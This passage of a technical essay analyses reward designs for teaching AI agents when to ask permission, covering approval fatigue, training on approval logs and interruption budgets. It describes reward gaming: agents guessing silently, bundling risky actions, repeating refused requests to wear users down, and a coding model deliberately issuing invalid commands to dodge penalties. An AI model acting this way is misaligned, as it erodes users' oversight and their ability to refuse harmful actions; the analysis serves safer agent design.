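| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 67% |
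| 4 | 10 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.2 | 100% |
| 4 | 46 | −2.4 | 15% |

The agent that asks ten irrelevant questions gets a slightly higher reward than the one that asks two good questions and stops. That may be reasonable in HiL-Bench, where an agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task, but it would be a poor fit for an approver whose attention fades.

Trinh and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 programming tasks and, separately, on 120 database tasks. They tested each version on 30 tasks it had not seen. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved improved in both cases. Training on only one kind of task also led the model to ask better questions in the other kind, though these gains were smaller.

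The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of noticing what it can't work out for itself. The rise in precision supports this, because a model that had only learned to ask more would probably have become less precise. But the test had only 30 tasks, so a single task changes the result by more than three percentage points. Every task also contained several blockers, so training never covered the case that matters most for permission, where the right number of requests is usually zero.

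### PACT and the hidden price of a needless question

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained a simulated household robot to decide whether to ask before helping. The robot worked with simulated people for several days and could learn their routines. Each decision earned one of four rewards, where *c* is the charge for a question:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
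| Robot asks | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| Robot acts without asking | −1 | 1 |

If *q* is the chance that the question is needed, the expected rewards are:

asking: *q*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *q*)*c* = *q* − *c*

acting: (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*

Asking pays when *q* − *c* > 1 − 2*q*, which gives:

*q* > (1 + *c*)/3

Even when the penalty for asking, *c*, is zero, the robot should therefore ask only if the chance that it needs to is above one in three. A needless question incurs the penalty and forgoes the point that the robot would have earned by acting correctly, so it lowers the reward by 1 + *c*. A developer who sets *c* at 0.1, expecting a light penalty, has in effect set a penalty of 1.1.

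By the same reasoning, failing to ask a needed question lowers the reward by 2 − *c*, which is never more than twice the penalty for asking a needless one. That ratio may suit a robot that might fetch the wrong cup. In the running example, a mistaken deletion does 1,000 times as much harm as an interruption, yet under this reward the agent should delete the branches unless it thinks the chance of a mistake is at least a third.

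He and colleagues also trained a version with separate penalties for asking and for making an error. It should ask when the chance of an error exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error, which is the cost rule for a perfect approver. With penalties of 1 for asking and 1,000 for an error, the threshold is 0.1%. The two versions performed about equally well. Both were highly accurate and asked fewer questions than some of the robots that relied on prompting alone. They tended to ask often in the first days and less as they learned about the person.

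To compare the robots, the researchers divided accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. On this measure, a robot that is right 60% of the time without asking questions would have to be right 90% of the time to get the same score if it asked one at every other step.

The reward for Pulse, the model that Zhuang and colleagues trained to interrupt another agent, also implicitly sets how likely a real conflict must be before the model should interrupt. If a correct choice earns one point and a needless interruption earns none, interrupting has a higher expected reward than staying silent when the chance of a real conflict is above 50%. Deducting a point for a needless interruption raises that threshold to 67%. Pulse did become more selective, as described earlier, and the scores of the agent it was watching rose from 69.2% to 71.9% on one set of tasks and from 43.8% to 46.4% on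 another.

### Crediting the information an answer adds

A reward that only counts questions gives "Which year do you mean?" and "Could you provide more context?" the same score. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this with CIGAsk, which credits a question according to how much the user's reply helps.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A separate copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The credit is based on:

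log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

Suppose the reply "2019" raises the probability from 30% to 90%. The log probability rises by log 3, or about 1.1, which CIGAsk multiplies by 0.3 to give a credit of 0.33. If the agent asks for more context and the user repeats the question, the probability hardly changes and the credit is close to zero.

A further bonus teaches the model when to ask. The model gets +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and −0.3 for failing to ask about one. It also gets −0.3 for asking about a clear question, and zero for answering a clear question directly. On its own, this bonus favours asking when the probability of ambiguity is above one in three, which is also PACT's threshold when asking carries no penalty. Raising the bonus and the penalties together leaves that threshold unchanged but gives them more weight relative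 to the reward for a correct answer.

Li and colleagues tested each part by removing it. These are the results for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about financial reports. The answer score measures overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| No information credit | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
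| No bonus for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The model asks mostly because of the bonus, while the information credit makes its questions more useful. The answer score fell to 0.607 when the model in training, rather than a separate, unchanging copy, scored the questions.

The full version still makes many needless requests for clarification. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, and at that rate roughly 61% of the model's requests would be about clear questions. If only 1% of the questions were ambiguous, that share would be 97%.

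The information credit is also hard to apply to permission requests. It requires a known correct answer and rewards only what the agent learns. The agent may learn nothing new from an approval and still need it, because the approval grants authority.

### When training ignores the size of a penalty

The break-even points of these rewards are far above the one that the cost rule gives for deleting the branches:

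| Reward | Asking pays when the chance that it is relevant or needed exceeds |
|---|---|
| HiL-Bench, per-question part | 25% |
| PACT, free questions | 33% |
| CIGAsk, bonus for when to ask | 33% |
| Pulse, one point deducted | 67% |
| Cost rule, *H* = 1,000, *c* = 1, *d* = 13.6% | 0.74% |

Making the penalty for harm much larger may not help, because some training algorithms discard the difference in size. CIGAsk and Pulse both use GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same situation. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then normally divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

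Suppose that half the attempts in a group ask for permission and half act without asking, that the approver is perfect, and that a needed request earns no credit:

| Situation | Reward for asking | Reward for acting | After rescaling: asking | After rescaling: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action is harmful | 0 | −1,000 | +1 | −1 |
| The action is harmless | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

After rescaling, a needless request counts as much as a disaster. If the agent can't tell harmless actions from harmful ones, training favours asking only when more than half of them are harmful, instead of more than one in 1,000. A developer can keep the intended ratio by leaving out the division, or by dividing every group's rewards by the same number. The penalty in Pulse could still have an effect because the model had a third choice, adding information without pausing the agent, and the penalty made a needless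 interruption score worse than needless information.

Developers should therefore check how an agent's behaviour responds to a new interruption penalty. *When2Speak* (2026) trained models to join group conversations at the right moment and found that the weight of the penalty for false interruptions made little difference. The share of moments when a model wrongly stayed silent fell from 52.1% to between 18.6% and 21.8%, whichever weight the researchers used.

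### Teaching the cost calculation directly

A developer can also state the costs in the prompt and train the model to use them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju first measured how eight models decide without this training. Using records of real decisions, each model predicted an outcome, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose to act on the prediction or escalate. The prompt included a clue to how reliable the prediction was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved.

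For each model, the researchers estimated a threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. A model with a low threshold acts even when it is quite likely to be wrong. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so by this estimate those two would escalate more than half the time even with perfect accuracy. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. A developer who replaces one model with another may therefore get a very different number of requests from the same instructions.

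Telling a model the costs helped most when it could also reason before deciding. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the right threshold was 75%, and the models made the right choice this often:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

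The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation, without a reward. The model learned to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and escalate if the result exceeded the cost of escalating. With an accuracy of 91% and an error cost of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4, or 0.36, which is below the cost of escalating, so the model should act. With an error cost of 20, the result is 1.8, which is above it, so the model should escalate.

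After this training, the model chose correctly 100% of the time on a set of film preferences it had not seen in training. But when the researchers removed the clue about accuracy from the hotel and loan tasks, it was right only about 84% of the time. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Many of the test cases had such extreme penalties that a rough guess was enough, but when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for an escalation, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

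The training therefore taught the model to apply the rule, but not to judge its own reliability. For permission requests, a developer could get the missing number from logs, for example by checking how often users have had to reverse deletions on a shared server. Stating the penalties separately also lets a company change them without retraining the model. The worked examples would also need to include the catch rate.

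### A simulated approver who gets tired

None of these rewards accounts for the effect of one request on the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this effect with a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a certain number of requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. One test used 125 deliberately difficult actions and a reviewer who began to tire after 25 requests. The share of dangerous actions let through was 57% when every action was escalated and 42% when 64% of actions were.

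The simulation assumes the decline that makes some requests better left out, so it can't show how real people behave. It also only adjusted the threshold of a program that checks an agent's actions. The fatigue-aware systems of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, learned from simulated experts who tire, but those systems sorted images. No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent against an approver whose catch rate falls with each request, so what follows is a proposal.

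In each training session, the agent would work through a series of actions, a few of them harmful. It could act, ask, leave an action undone or choose a safer method. If it asked about a harmful action after *k* earlier requests, the simulated approver would refuse with probability:

*d*ₖ = *d*₀(1 − *s*)ᵏ

Here *d*₀ is the catch rate at the start and *s* is the share of it that each request removes. Values of 17% and 2.4% roughly match the decline among Anthropic's testers. Suppose a session has 50 actions and the last one is harmful:

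| | Agent asks about all 50 | Agent asks about the five riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for the harmful action | 5.2% | 15.4% |
| Expected harm | 948 | 846 |
| Charge for needless requests | 49 | 4 |
| Total loss | 997 | 850 |

The more selective agent does better, mainly because its important request reaches a less tired approver. Both still lose heavily, so the sessions should include safer options, such as saving a copy of the branches before deleting them.

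The credit for a request should depend on whether it was needed, regardless of the approver's answer. If approvers catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, a grader that treated every approved request as needless would mislabel 86.4% of the needed ones, and training would discourage the requests that matter most. Rewarding every approved request would be no better, because an agent could earn credit by repeatedly asking about harmless actions. In a simulation, the developer knows which actions are harmful and can label them in advance.

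The penalty for harm should apply even if the approver approved the action. Otherwise the agent could benefit from wearing the approver out before proposing something dangerous. An agent trained this way might still learn to write requests that a tired person finds easy to accept. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

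The simulated approvers should also differ in how attentive they are at first, how fast they tire and how well they recover after a break. An agent trained with a single attention curve might learn to ask exactly 20 times because that happened to work in the simulation.

### How an agent can exploit the reward

An agent may guess silently when the penalty for a wrong guess is too small. Suppose it scores 1 for a finished task and 0 for a failed one, and loses 0.1 for asking a question. If it is 95% sure that "old branches" means the local ones, guessing scores 0.95 on average and asking scores 0.9. A penalty of 2 for a wrong guess lowers the average for guessing to 0.85, which makes asking the better choice. *IACM-RL* (2026) penalizes guessing more directly, deducting 0.8 when an agent fills in a value that neither the user nor a tool supplied. This also discourages lucky guesses, which a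 penalty for wrong results would miss.

A penalty for each message encourages an agent to bundle its questions. If the penalty is 0.1, an agent loses 0.4 for asking four questions separately but only 0.1 for asking them in one message. The reward in *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives a question 0.8 for covering one missing item and 1.0 for covering them all, so the highest-scoring message asks about everything at once. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added a penalty for stacking questions when training a model for clinical counselling.

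Other designs discourage bundled questions from the start. HiL-Bench counts each question towards one blocker at most. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to clarify research requests, giving each message a format score of 1 for one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for three or more.

Bundling is more dangerous in a permission request. "Run the tests, install the package and delete the old branches?" can lead a user to approve three very different actions with one click. But one message about four similar harmless edits may be easier on the user than four interruptions. A penalty of 0.6 for each message plus 0.4 for each decision in it would account for both the interruption and the decisions. The total penalty for the four edits would be 2.2 if the agent asked about them together and 4 if it asked separately. The developer could also forbid the agent from combining a risky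 action with anything else.

Letting an agent ask some questions without penalty encourages it to use them all. Suppose the first three questions carry no penalty and a relevant one earns a reward of 0.3. A question with a 5% chance of being relevant is then worth 0.015 on average, so the agent should ask three questions in every task, however clear the instructions are. Penalizing every question, including the first, removes this incentive. PACT limits the number of questions per day but also penalizes each one.

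An agent can earn more reward by repeating a refused request if the user sometimes gives in. Suppose finishing the task adds 10 to the reward, each request subtracts 1, and the user has a 20% chance of approving something she has already refused. Each new attempt then gains 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average, and after five attempts the agent has a 67% chance of at least one approval. The chance may be higher if the user is getting tired.

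IntentRL deducts 4 points for the first repeated question, 8 for the second and 12 for the third. When Luo and colleagues removed this penalty and their others, the model asked more repetitive and off-topic questions, and its two scores for matching what the user wanted fell from 36.4% to 12.7% and from 27.5% to 15.8%.

For permission requests, the developer could also withhold all credit for the task if the agent gets approval by repeating a refused request. A request should count as a repeat, even if reworded, unless something relevant has changed. For example, the agent has a good reason to ask again if it has since saved copies of all eleven branches.

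## Using approvals and denials as training data

Every permission request leaves a record of what the agent proposed and how the user answered. These records take almost no effort to collect, so a developer may want to train an agent on them, treating approvals as examples of actions users want and refusals as examples of actions they don't. But users who approve by habit also approve actions they don't want, so some of the approvals would be mislabeled.

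### How much one answer reveals

Suppose users want 95% of the actions an agent asks about and ought to refuse the other 5%. They also refuse 3% of the actions they want. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, 10,000 requests would divide like this:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 9,215 | 285 | 9,500 |
| Unwanted | 432 | 68 | 500 |
| Total | 9,647 | 353 | 10,000 |

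Users wanted 95.5% of the actions they approved, only half a percentage point more than the 95.0% the developer could have assumed without looking at their answers. Only 19% of the actions they refused were unwanted, so an agent trained to avoid whatever users refuse would mostly learn to avoid actions they wanted.

If users caught 95% of unwanted actions, 99.7% of approved actions would be wanted and 62.5% of refused ones unwanted. In the symbols used earlier, the probability that an approved action was wanted is:

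(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *d*)]

When *d* equals *f*, users refuse wanted and unwanted actions equally often, so their answers carry no information about which actions they want. Anthropic's testers came close to this after 50 requests, when they caught about 5% of unwanted actions.

Repeated approvals may add little evidence that a user wants an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the agent could stop asking about them. Suppose an action has a 95% chance of being wanted before any approvals, and users never refuse actions they want. If a user has a separate 13.6% chance of catching a problem at each prompt, ten approvals of the same kind of action raise the probability that it is wanted to 98.8%. But if 13.6% of users read everything and the rest read nothing, ten approvals raise it to only 95.7%, the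 same as one approval. The difference is important for deletions, though it hardly matters for web searches. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and shouldn't by itself count as a lasting preference.

The meaning of "wanted" is also unclear. In Yan's simulated day, about a fifth of the approvals from people who judged every action were for things they hadn't asked the assistant to do. Probably some of these people welcomed the extra help and others didn't notice it, but a log would record both kinds of approval the same way.

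### How habitual approval can reinforce itself

If a developer treats habitual approvals as consent, training on them makes the agent more willing to propose similar actions, or to take them without asking. Users who approve by habit don't object, so the next log looks like evidence that the change was right.

The approval rate can even rise as the agent gets worse. Suppose the share of unwanted proposals doubles after training, while users' catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as it did between the early and late requests in Anthropic's experiment:

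| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted share of proposals | 5% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 17% | 5% |
| Approval rate | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| Unwanted actions approved, per 10,000 requests | 415 | 950 |

The doubling is an assumption, but a developer who watched only the approval rate would count this as an improvement. Once the agent stops asking about some kind of action, users can no longer refuse it, so the mistake won't appear in the log.

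The problem may be worst among the people who delegate most. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often. This held for 48 of the 77 combinations of development activity and action type that the researchers tested.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a related loop in simulation, with users' spoken reactions in place of permission clicks. Small language models practised online shopping by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one experiment, the judge was a separate model that read the simulated customer's reaction. It mistook polite surrender for success, as when a customer thanked the agent for trying and left. After the first night, three of the five agents trained this way hardly bought anything, each having learned from one to three of these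 mistakes.

In another experiment, a service agent's simulated customers couldn't see whether it had changed their booking or order. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it chose for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. A programmer who approves a command without being able to see its effect is in a similar position.

Across 97 of the shopping agents, those with a higher share of failures in their training data tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). The experiments show that a handful of false approvals can ruin a model that keeps learning from its own work. However, the models were very small and became worse at their job rather than bolder, so the results don't establish that permission logs make agents overreach.

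### What a refusal rules out

The programmer might refuse to let her agent delete the eleven branches because she wants to warn her colleagues first, because she objects to deleting one of them, or because she never wants the agent to touch the server. An agent that treats her refusal as a rejection of the whole approach could stop cleaning up branches altogether, including the ones on her laptop that she wanted deleted.

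An agent can also interpret a refusal too narrowly. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, after having several requests refused during a debugging session, Codex stopped asking but kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. The researchers propose letting users distinguish "you are not allowed to read my passwords file" from a ban on anything that requires the password.

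The agent has to obey a refusal, but the developer can leave the wider approach unlabelled in the training data until the user explains the refusal. This is safer because obeying a mistaken refusal blocks only one action, while training on it could affect every later task.

### Hedwig and the 90% rule

*Hedwig* describes a coding agent, also called Hedwig, that learns when to check in with a developer. The agent first applies fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder. A simple statistical model then scores each remaining action using 13 features, including the size of the change, earlier refusals and whether the files are security-sensitive. In the paper's demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 run without notifying the developer, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 need the developer's approval.

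Each approval or denial adjusts the model. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file, while three refusals of changes to a more sensitive file make it more likely to ask. Hedwig also stores the developer's written corrections and adds the relevant ones to later prompts.

If a developer approves at least 90% of requests, Hedwig infers that they want fewer check-ins. But developers who approve out of habit can easily reach that rate. With the 13.6% catch rate for unwanted actions and 3% of wanted actions refused, the approval rate stays above 90% until about 66% of proposed actions are unwanted. With a 95% catch rate, it falls below 90% once about 8% are unwanted. Hedwig limits the damage by using this inference to loosen review only of low-risk plans. Developers can also inspect what it has inferred and revoke it for a single topic.

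Hedwig's evaluation was tiny, covering two coding tasks run once for each of two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, with 11 file changes in total. The researchers first gave Hedwig 20 made-up decisions from each developer. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a language-model judge considered worth a check-in, plus two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in an instruction file, asked about two of the four. For the permissive developer, the judge considered no check-ins necessary. Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never asked.

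The test used simulated developers who always answered according to their preferences. It therefore left out approval by habit, which is the main reason to doubt learning from approvals and denials. A controlled study would need real people, some of them tired, and a way to find out afterwards which actions they had wanted.

### Predicting what a person would allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether someone would let an agent share a piece of personal data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel service. They asked 205 people about imagined tasks. Participants could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always, so their answers also recorded whether each decision was meant to apply once or every time.

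The researchers used only the "always" and "never" answers, 7,563 of them from 181 people. Their system gave a language model each person's earlier choices and background, along with predictions based on people who had chosen similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 69% for always sharing. It shared 15.2% of the items people had refused to share and withheld 14.8% of those they had allowed.

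When the system acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered just 25.9% of requests, so the person would still have to decide the rest. A short history raised accuracy from 66.9% with no earlier choices to 77.7% with choices from one to four tasks.

The system withheld 87.5% of the payment details people would have shared, and for social apps it shared 23.3% of the items they would have withheld. If the agent asks the person whenever the system predicts a refusal, wrongly withholding something leads to only one more interruption. Information shared by mistake, such as a passport number, can't be taken back, so a developer should require more confidence before sharing than before asking.

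Accuracy here means agreement with people's choices, which weren't always good. When participants mistakenly thought a task needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A perfect predictor would reproduce this oversharing. The researchers also left out every answer in which the person wanted to be asked again. Those made up more than half of the answers about data the tasks did need, so the results cover the decisions people were most willing to settle in advance.

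One advantage of these answers over a permission log is that they were probably more considered than clicks made in the middle of a task. The researchers asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them that the agent might request unnecessary data, and nobody was trying to finish other work.

### Better labels and what they cost

A developer can get similarly careful judgements about real requests by having a rested person review a sample of the log the next day, without seeing the original answers. Suppose this reviewer catches 95% of unwanted actions and wrongly rejects 3% of wanted ones. Among 1,000 approvals from the first example, the reviewer would reject about 43 correctly and about 29 wrongly. At a minute each, the review would take nearly 17 hours. A second reviewer could check the rejections in a little over an hour, and would reverse almost all the mistaken ones if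 the two reviewers' errors were unrelated.

Reviewing an action later also lets people see what it did. *RLHS* (2025) argues mathematically that hindsight feedback generally leaves a trained model better aligned with people's interests than immediate feedback does. It proposes simulating outcomes so that training doesn't have to wait for real ones, though a simulation could miss that a colleague needed one of the deleted branches.

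Later reversals and complaints take less of people's time to collect, and at least one company has used similar signals in production. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. When Cursor compared versions, users kept the newer model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These figures concern code edits, which users can inspect, and most of the feedback arrived within an hour. Feedback on other actions could take much longer. For example, a colleague might not notice for weeks that an agent had deleted a branch.

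Silence is weak evidence of consent. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes in its proofs that when an agent makes a clear mistake, the user's correction identifies the right action, but users can correct only the mistakes they notice. The paper's model also allows preferences to change, so a user who reverses an earlier decision may only have changed her mind.

Edits to a plan are more informative than a click because they show what was wrong. A user who responds to a plan to delete branches with "Only the branches on my laptop" rejects the deletion on the server and approves the rest of the job. But edits are rarer than clicks, and somebody has to interpret them. Hedwig learns from plan corrections, although its evaluation didn't measure how much they helped.

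A developer can plant requests with known answers to estimate how much weight to give users' other answers. Anthropic used planted requests to measure its testers' catch rate, not to train an agent. A developer could put a measured catch rate into the formula above and record an approval as a 95.5% chance that the user wanted the action, rather than as a certainty. The estimate would have to come from groups of users, so it could be badly wrong for any one of them.

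The developer could also give less weight to answers from late in a session. If users refuse 3% of wanted actions throughout, Anthropic's figures imply:

| Position in session | Catch rate | Approved actions that were wanted | Refused actions that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 95.7% | 23% |
| After 50 or more requests | 5% | 95.1% | 8% |

Weighting by position would improve the refusals more than the approvals, which reveal little even early on. Approvals that came too fast for the user to have read the request could also be discounted, but it may be more useful to record whether the user opened the list of changes first. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected such lists when reviewing code were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without close review. This compares different people, though, so it doesn't prove that opening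 the list makes a particular answer more careful.

Discarding doubtful answers can also harm training. Kongsilp built a stricter judge that discarded any reaction without a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of reactions in which users complained politely or gave up as successes, down from 15.8%, but recognized only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. After two weeks, four of the five agents trained with it scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by agents trained on true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although their training examples were still clean. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of examples.

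An agent can also exploit cases that its training ignores. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model issued an invalid command, and the model learned to issue them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. If a developer ignored every approval given in under a second, an agent could avoid correction by making requests that users approve quickly.

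After an agent has learned to stop asking about a kind of action, the developer can still send a small random share of those actions to a reviewer. Reviewing one in 50 adds little work and could reveal that users approved the earlier requests only out of habit. If an action can't be undone, the review has to happen before it runs.

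## Testing whether an agent asks the right amount

A developer who has trained an agent to be selective about its questions still has to find out whether it asks too much, too little or about the wrong things. The easiest measure is the number of questions per task, but it is hard to interpret. An agent may ask few questions because it has worked out what it needs to know, or because it guesses.

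### What a count of questions leaves out

*Ask Less, Ask Better*, the October 2026 study of interruption budgets, tested models on simulated technical support for a phone company. GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher, out of 100, than when it couldn't ask. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Counting questions alone would not show that GPT-4.1 gained less from asking.

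*PersonaCUABench* (2026) sorted 609 questions that computer-using agents asked simulated users. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been confirmations the user wanted, because agents asked far more often when the user had requested to review the action first.

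Agents can also ask too little. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, some missing details were in the user's history and others were known only to the user. The best agent obtained only 44.3% of the details that it had to ask for. Rewarding agents for asking fewer questions would make this worse. Measures such as Ask-F1 separate relevant questions from irrelevant ones, but they treat all relevant questions as equally useful and easy to answer.

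### The attention cost of a question

*Ask Less, Ask Better* measures how often an agent asks separately from how well it asks. An interruption budget caps the number of discretionary requests an agent may make during one task. An attention cost then charges for each request the agent does make:

cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

*r* is the question's readability, from 0 to 20, and *v* is its value, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores after reading the conversation up to that point, without seeing the user's reply. A question has a high value only if the agent needs an answer that it doesn't have and can't look up, and the user can supply it. The cost is therefore 1 for a question with the top score on both measures and 3 for a question that scores 0 on both.

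Suppose a customer with a single order wants to exchange one of two lamps in it, and the agent sends three messages:

| What the agent asks | *r* | *v* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which lamp to exchange | 16 | 8 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Whether this is the right order | 18 | 1 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 |
| For the approval that shop policy requires | – | – | 0 |

The conversation's total penalty is 3.4. If the second question had been as useful and readable as the first, the penalty would have been 2.8 with the same number of questions.

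To check the formula, two annotators judged which conversation in each of 120 pairs was more tiring, without seeing the formula's results. In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators agreed with the formula 75% of the time (95% confidence interval 64.5% to 84.9%). Most of this agreement came from the value score, which matched their judgment 73.6% of the time on its own. Readability alone matched it 57.3% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

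The check supports penalizing pointless questions more heavily, but provides little evidence about the penalty for reading effort. The researchers picked pairs of conversations with the same number of questions but total penalties that differed by at least half a unit, which makes agreement easier. The annotators also read finished conversations, so they could not report the fatigue of someone who has to answer the questions.

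### What a budget saves and loses

The main experiment covered eight models and 382 tasks in four areas: retail, airline and phone support, and online shopping. Each model attempted each task three times under each limit. Once an agent reached its limit, the software rejected further discretionary requests and instructed the agent to continue with the information it had.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward, out of 100 | Share of reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
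|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

Agents allowed one question kept 86% of the reward, but those allowed none still kept 72%, so the last column is the fairer measure. By that measure, agents allowed one question lost half the benefit of asking.

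The effect also depended on the type of task. In online shopping, agents limited to one message kept 93% of the gain from asking, because they could ask about size, colour and price together. In the three kinds of customer support, they kept between 20% and 35%. With a budget of one message, 64% of messages contained more than one question, up from 52.5% with no limit, but agents asked fewer questions overall, 1.7 per task instead of 5.4.

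Telling the models to ask sparingly worked less well than a cap. A prompt explaining that each question takes the user's time and attention reduced that burden by only 16%.

### Checking questions against memory

A budget limits the number of questions but doesn't improve them, so the researchers added a memory-guided review. Before sending a question, the model checks it against a word-for-word record of what the user has said and notes on what its tools have found. It then approves the question, rewrites it, or blocks it if the answer is already available.

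With the same budgets, this review cut attention cost by a further 12.7% and lowered task reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions rated 4 or below, but only 5% of those rated 8 or above. A review without the memory removed good and bad questions at similar rates. In phone support, GPT-6 Astra asked again about a phone line the customer had already identified at a rate of 36% without the memory and 1% with it.

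The review also blocked some questions it should have allowed. When a shopping page listed the available sizes, the model sometimes treated the list as if it showed which size the shopper wanted. Agents with the review learned 22.6% of the shoppers' unstated requirements, compared with 28.3% for agents that had only a budget. When the researchers made the model give a specific reason for each block, the average shopping reward across three models rose from 40.0 to 45.2. The value score covers only the questions an agent asks, so it could not have exposed this problem. A test therefore also needs a list of what the agent should have found out.

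### Comparing agents at equal cost

An agent that asks less usually costs less and achieves less, so comparing rewards alone is unfair to it. A fairer test compares it with a mix of other policies that has the same average cost. Suppose an agent with the review costs 2 units per task and earns 52 points. Without the review, it costs 1 unit and earns 48 points with a budget of one, or 3 units and 54 points with a budget of two. Choosing between those budgets by coin toss would cost 2 units and earn 51 points on average, so the review adds one point at the same cost.

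In the actual study, the difference was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 0.8. The review saved attention mainly by asking less, and there is no clear evidence that it got more reward from the attention it used.

Whether a saving is worth its price depends on how much the user values attention. With no limit, agents cost 4.42 units per task, and with a budget of three they cost 2.84. The budget therefore saved 1.58 units and lost 2.8 points of reward:

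break-even value = 2.8 / 1.58 ≈ 1.8 points per unit

A user who would give up more than 1.8 points to avoid one unit of attention cost is better off with the budget. The budget avoided about 94 questions per 100 tasks but lost the equivalent of 2.8 completed tasks, or one task for every 34 questions avoided. Many people would rather answer 34 questions than have a task fail, though perhaps not if the task were trivial.

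The best budget also differs between models. With no limit, GPT-6 Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than seven points per unit of attention, while the other six gained at most 3.3. Applying the same tight budget to all eight would penalize the two that ask best.

### Required confirmations and simulated users

Neither the question budget nor the measure of user attention counts requests that company policy requires, such as confirming a customer's identity or getting approval before cancelling an order. This prevents an agent from staying within its budget by skipping a safeguard. But people have to read required requests too, and there were more than three per task. If each counts as one unit of attention, the reduction in attention used falls from 73% to 38% with a budget of one question, from 52% to 27% with two, and from 36% to 17% with three. A developer concerned about approval fatigue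 should report both sets of figures.

The exemption also means the study is mostly about clarifying questions. When agents had no limit, 76% of their discretionary requests asked for information, 19% offered suggestions and only 5% sought confirmation. The results don't show how many permission requests a coding agent should make.

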